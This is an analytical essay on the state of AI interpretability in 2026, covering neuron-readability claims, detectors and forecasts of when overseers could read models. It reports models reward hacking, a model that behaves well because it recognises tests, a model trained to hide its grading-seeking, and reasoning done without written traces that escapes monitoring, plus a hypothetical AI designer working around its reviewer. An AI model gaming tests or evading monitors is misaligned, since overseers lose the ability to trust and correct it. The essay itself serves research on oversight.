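In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped build this case and worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI, withdrew it. Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its main examples. Cammarata presents the essay, nearly 26,000 words long, as an informal working hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

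When Cammarata looked again at the neuron that responds to cats and cars, it was responding to a sharp V shape that widens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, lists fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water among the other things that excite the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it. On this reading, the neuron responds to a single property, and people had described it by the wrong one.

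*Zoom In* also showed a signal for cars spreading into a set of dog neurons, which Olah and Cammarata interpreted as one concept hidden among others. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination back out, and that nobody has published a second circuit of the right shape. In the new interpretation, which 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera. The old tool, which generated the picture that most activated a neuron, kept producing dogs because the training photographs were full of them.

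Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and gradually extends to related things. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letter pair "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. The neuron looks arbitrary at the end of training, even though each step made sense.

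The two accounts differ on what should happen when a network has too few neurons. If it uses superposition, its neurons should start to combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. According to DeepTech深科技, the remaining neurons detected broader versions of the same features, such as curves in general instead of curves at one angle. However, that layer deals largely with simple shapes and textures, so unrelated concepts have less opportunity to share a neuron. Cammarata also updated InceptionV1's design while keeping its size and training data the same. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, and in the updated version 99 to 100 per cent were.

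Other researchers had been working in the same direction. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, had expected in 2013 that looking inside a model would not be too hard.

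### How to count a neuron's jobs

The figure that attracted most attention concerns Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models have a slightly more elaborate rule than the one for a simple unit. If x is the list of numbers for the current token, then

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where g and u are lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises with positive ones. The neuron then adds a·d to the running list, where d is a fixed direction. Because u·x can be positive or negative, a neuron can push along d or against it, and it may do so for different reasons. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

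From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 his project at OpenAI explained about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model. DeepTech深科技 rightly warns against comparing the two figures, since the models, tools and standards all changed.

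AI agents did much of the analysis. An agent looks at the texts that activate a neuron, proposes a function, examines the neuron's connections to others and searches for counterexamples. A second agent, which sees only the written description, then tests it by composing new texts that should activate the neuron and similar ones that should not. The researchers ran this test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Among the descriptions they could evaluate this way, 76 per cent of the texts that should have activated the neuron did so strongly, as did 11 per cent of those that should not have. This is a respectable result on a fair test, but the description of any one neuron remains far from certain.

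The 90 per cent also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or three depends on how weak a response the auditor counts. He didn't think a single score mattered much and kept a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

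*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this both when the prompt is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron will appear to have two unrelated jobs if an auditor lists its inputs, but only one if the auditor looks at its output. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, or fewer.

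In November, Goodfire published a more careful study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results support the general picture but don't confirm the 90 per cent figure. This model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that the weak activations contribute little to the model's predictions, which gives researchers a better reason to ignore them.

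Tigges and colleagues then tested the written descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The comparison with random text makes this test fairly easy. If a neuron rarely fires, most of the passages the judge flags could still be false positives, as with the probes for deception.

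In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any passage in a collection of ten billion tokens. Even so, Tigges and colleagues say explicitly that some neurons are polysemantic, a milder position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

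### The replies

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) recounts the sceptical reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings, and he objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook significantly. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims further than he did, and said he doesn't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

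Potts's remark was fairer in October than it is now, since Goodfire has published measurements. The most useful reply to those came at the end of November from a group that posts as inneratom-ai. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, accepted the 2.9 per cent allowance and asked how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 in the largest. But large models have so many more neurons that the number in use on each token still went up:

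| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also pointed out that Goodfire had left one always-active part of its model untouched. Counting that part, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8 per cent. The group has not yet tested the 90 per cent claim.

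In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) believes that networks compress features in the running list that passes from layer to layer, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where overlapping features would interfere too much with the calculations. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but superposition would still be a problem for probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders, which usually read the running list.

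### Ninety per cent and 0.01 per cent

Cammarata's figure and Hilton's differ by a factor of 9,000, but both could be roughly right, because Cammarata's is about how many parts a researcher can label, while Hilton's is about how much of the model's working anyone can explain.

Cammarata estimates that 97 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have recognisable functions, counting those with two. If the same share of neurons in the largest Gemma model had recognisable functions, about 277,000 of the neurons needed for a typical token would have labels and about 9,000 would not. Someone trying to explain why the model wrote "safe" at the end of a bridge report would have a very long list of labels, but would still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce that word.

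Errors in the labels would also compound. If each label had a 90 per cent chance of being right and the mistakes were independent, the chance that every label along a path of 88 neurons was right would be 0.9⁸⁸, or just under 0.01 per cent. (Hilton's figure may not come from this kind of calculation.) The labels also cover only neurons, so even a complete atlas of them could omit procedures that rely on attention heads. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama computes what Carla believes about her cup largely through attention heads, which retrieve information that the model stored earlier in the story.

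Hilton's colleagues set an unusually demanding standard for understanding a network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of calculating how often a model would fail catastrophically from the structure of what it has learned, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. A label such as "responds to deadlines" contributes very little to that calculation. By this standard, 0.01 per cent may even be too high, though Winer was giving a personal view and doesn't mention the figure.

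testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related point by setting Goodfire's results against the field's original aim of anticipating behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Researchers base their descriptions on the texts they have. The blind tests go some way beyond those, but an agent that writes new texts from a description will mostly explore what the description already covers. The BERT neuron whose pattern vanished on new data is a warning here.

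### How much does an overseer need to read?

Telling whether a model reasons about people or only about physics requires far less than Hilton's standard. A detector needs only a pattern that reliably accompanies reasoning about people, and it can work even if the rest of the network can't be interpreted. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues could read what Noor believed from Mistral's activations, before anyone had traced how a language model works out what someone believes.

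Readable neurons would make such detectors easier to build. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on their descriptions, their effects on the output and the passages that most activated them, without training anything on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. An overseer could similarly collect every neuron whose description mentions reviewers, inspectors or approval, and watch them while the system designs a bridge. She would not need to think of impatience in advance if one of the descriptions mentioned it.

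A researcher would find some neurons hard to classify from their labels alone. A neuron for safety margins, for example, could be part of a calculation about steel or a prediction about an inspector. To find out which, she would have to trace its connections or switch it off and see what changed. This is much more manageable than explaining the whole model because it involves only one small part of the computation.

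Showing that the system contains no model of its reviewers would be harder, even setting aside the formal results on how difficult such searches can be. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If researchers don't understand 2 to 4 per cent of them, between 66,000 and 131,000 poles remain unexplained. Han and colleagues listed only about 1,300 neurons as the most important for a social task in Mistral-Small. Even a network understood that well could therefore have room among its unlabelled parts for a working model of the person who signs off the bridge.

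## Is twenty years a reasonable horizon?

Taken as a forecast, Garrabrant's guess runs from February 2021 to February 2041, and more than a quarter of that time has passed. It is hard to score, partly because Garrabrant made it on the condition that researchers "really try".

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a podcast interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. If the number rose steadily from 10 to 300, researchers did about 775 researcher-years of work in that time, over 60 per cent of it in the last two years. Another fourteen years at 300 researchers would add 4,200. Most of the effort is therefore recent or still to come, so extrapolating from the results so far in a straight line may be too pessimistic, unless the early results were the easiest to get.

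### What the first years produced

Researchers have made the most progress with concepts they can name. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking in Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. As in the vortex experiment, the researchers found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations without hacking from average activations with it. They used simple artificial coding examples. To check what the direction meant, they looked for the internet passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when somebody runs a speed test. Since a direction found from code was also activated by prose about the same idea, it is less likely to reflect a quirk of the coding examples. The probes detected hacking that a language model reading the written reasoning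 had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and this is its own account. The test conditions were also favourable, because these models hacked in 50 to 96 per cent of runs. A bridge-designing model that took account of its reviewer on one job in a thousand would be much harder to catch without many false alarms.

Researchers have made the least progress in reading a whole network as one reads a program. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson were still working on this with a one-layer transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Features share a narrow channel, so if you calculate from the weights how strongly one feature drives another, you may get a large number for two that never occur together, such as footbridges and opera. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it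 is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Even a perfect dictionary of features would leave these connections in place, so the researchers are trying to learn which ones a reader can safely delete.

| What researchers had to solve | Partial answers, with dates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Define information about people | Usable information (2020), conditional probing (2021), epiplexity (2026) | A measure of the structure that concerns people |
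| Find a named concept | Characters' beliefs and users' traits (2024), reward hacking (September 2026) | Known error rates on rare, realistic cases |
| Find a concept nobody named | Written descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (May 2026), the Jacobian lens (July), the J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October) | Descriptions accurate enough to trust alone |
| Show that the model uses it | Swaps that change a belief and the answer (2024–2025) | A way to know that a failed edit missed nothing |
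| Keep up with new models | A linear correction that revives old probes (2026) | Tests on models built differently |
| Read the whole network | A one-layer model (August 2026) | Everything larger |
| Show that a concept is absent | Exact erasure for linear readers (2023) | A guarantee for other readers |

Garrabrant said in 2021 that the work might depend on a concept nobody had defined. It is still undefined, and people working without it have made most of the progress that can be dated.

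### The case for an earlier date

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reaching a point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. Those dates, 2030 to 2035, are well within Garrabrant's horizon. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, the full scan could come three to nine years after the systems it is needed for.

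Amodei's optimism came partly from a blind exercise. A group at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever the programs that grade it would score highly, and to hide this. The group then gave the model and a sample of its training data to four teams who did not know what was wrong. After an open-ended search, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its root cause. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded and that interpretability tools helped some of them.

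Access to the training data made that exercise easier. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, AI investigators without the training data succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time, even with a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic has at most thirteen months to meet its goal of "reliably" detecting "most" problems. That looks very unlikely for hidden motives, though easier problems could count towards "most".

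Amodei's other evidence is also out of date, but for a different reason. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. On those figures, the company had found about 3 per cent of them. Many researchers have since stopped treating cataloguing more features as the main way to understand a model, so the percentage no longer measures progress towards a goal they share.

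Automation is a better argument for an early date. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues) still listed automating interpretability research as an open problem. By late 2026, AI agents were labelling thousands of neurons. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

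"Well-characterized" is the important word in that title, because each failure came with a measure that let the agents try things and see what worked. Judging a proposal before anyone has run it is a different skill. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, and selecting the best of several models makes a chance result more likely. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

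How much this matters depends on the mix of work. Suppose Garrabrant was right about the pace in 2021, so that fourteen years of work remain. If agents make a share s of the work k times faster, the time needed is

14 × [(1 − s) + s / k] years.

If agents did 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, 14 years of work would take about four. If they sped up only half of it, the work would take nearly eight years, and even infinitely fast agents could not bring that below seven. Agents can speed up fitting probes and labelling features. They probably can't speed up deciding what should count as a model of a human, at least while models judge proposals as badly as they do now.

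If an AI bridge designer and the agent that checks it are versions of the same model, a developer who doubts the designer also has some reason to doubt the checker.

### The case that the date is too early, or the target wrong

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. The obstacles they listed included what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained and the way networks repair themselves after an edit. A newer obstacle they listed is that models increasingly act over many steps, calling other programs as they go, so researchers have to explain much more than one pass through the layers.

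They acknowledged that they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders without learning whether the tool was useful. They had measured success by how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt activations for a given number of active features, and had improved on that measure. Results on actual tasks were mixed. They had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it generally didn't. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody was looking for.

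Their favourite example of the new approach is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasoned about its testers. It scored zero for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best such direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than any from a sparse autoencoder. An edit like this can cause bad behaviour as well as uncover it, so the 8 per cent figure should be treated with some caution. Still, the researchers identified one kind of reasoning about people in a leading model and reduced its influence, while understanding very little of the rest of the network.

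Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way, from aiming mainly to understand networks fully to favouring work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on catching misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't express and on tracing the causes of bad behaviour, while still doing some basic science.

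Both teams have good reasons, but their horizons are much shorter than Garrabrant's. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and give extra weight to the chance that very capable AI is only two to five years away. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs seldom begin with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only what would work within ten years. The objection has some force here, because a ten-year limit would exclude work like defining what a system's insides have in common with people. The change of strategy makes a useful detector more likely but may delay the missing definition.

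Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are gloomier about the whole field. In the book's online supplement, *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, they guess that as of early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much money. The money may be growing. OpenAI has held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, which made the disputed claim that neurons are mostly readable, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Yudkowsky and Soares put the field between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be.

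In one of their examples, interpretability tools helped correct Llama-3.1-8B's answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce found that activations associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses were strong as the model answered. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but added that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

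Their fractions are guesses, as they say, and any forecast based on them depends almost entirely on the rate of improvement. If understanding doubles every year, the field needs 5.6 years to make up a factor of 50 and 12.3 years to make up a factor of 5,000. Starting from early 2025, it would finish between 2030 and 2037. If understanding doubles every two years, it would finish between 2036 and 2049. Nobody has measured the rate, and larger models may keep adding to the work.

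They also set a much higher standard than Garrabrant's coarse distinction requires. They compare networks with the chess program Deep Blue, whose engineers could have explained every number in it.

### Less reasoning on the page

Garrabrant's broad sense of "transparency" should include the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer, which an overseer can read. This kind of evidence barely existed when he spoke. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) calls it a "new and fragile" opportunity. Reading the text could reveal an intention to misbehave, but some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and developers might ruin the method by how they train later models.

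In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are already weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working, based on how long a strong contest student would need. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

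A student can answer the ramp question in a minute or two. Forty minutes is long enough to size a beam, notice that the reviewer dislikes thick beams, and think of a way to get around him.

Ordinary improvement seems to be a large part of the cause. Developers measure how uncertain a model is about the next token by its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token, in bits).

A model with an average surprise of 3 bits is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens, and at 2 bits, among 4. This number is the model's perplexity. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down, and that later training, by reinforcement or on text from other models, can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its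 reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but the researchers expect monitoring by written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity. If it holds, developers are losing this evidence by improving the very thing they most want to improve, and they are improving it quickly. From OpenAI's published records, the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the company's prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

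Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one of Lindsey's reasons for the change at Anthropic. Developers therefore have to use tools that read activations to learn some of what they used to learn from transcripts. These tools looked like a long-term research project in 2021, but developers now need them for models they already have.

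The deadline also depends on when a system able to exploit its reviewers arrives. If that happens in 2030, a reliable detector in 2035 will beat Garrabrant's date by six years but still be five years late. Automation may not help, because it speeds up the development of both detectors and the systems they need to catch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems taking over more and more of the work of building their successors.

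People have some control over the date. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. A pause in releases delays the public's use of a model, but it does less to delay the company's own use unless that stops too.

### Three deadlines

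"Twenty years" has no single answer because overseers might want any of three tools, and the arguments above bear on them differently.

The easiest goal is a detector for a concept that somebody can name, in a model that researchers have studied. Usable versions exist for evaluation awareness and reward hacking. The turn to practical work helps most here, and so does automation, since an agent can use a detector's hits and misses to improve it. The estimate that the field is 1/5,000th of the way there concerns a much fuller kind of understanding, so it hardly matters here. A detector for "this model is taking its reviewer's habits into account" looks like a project of a few years at most. The decline of written reasoning could slow it down, because researchers often need to know what a model was thinking to label their examples, and they can label fewer when the model writes less.

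A detector that works on an unfamiliar model is harder to build, and the speed of AI development matters most here. Suppose an important new model appears every four months, and refitting and testing the detector takes six. Every model will then have a successor before its detector is ready. Agents could cut the six months to a week, and then it would hardly matter that the old probes were outdated. A change of design would give them more trouble. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, according to draganover, which means that it passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so "layer 30" no longer refers to a single step in the computation. A calendar date means little for this tool, because overseers need to keep the refitting time shorter than the time between models.

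Certifying that a system contains no model of people is a separate problem, and a strict physics-only rule would require it. For networks in general, the obstacles are partly mathematical. More researchers, more money or faster agents can't remove the mathematical obstacles, but they might help avoid them by making it possible to build networks that are easier to inspect. Nanda and colleagues see some progress on such networks but no sign that the methods will become efficient enough for the leading models. The remainder that every feature dictionary leaves unexplained also matters most for this problem. Garrabrant's twenty years would be optimistic here even if AI stopped advancing.
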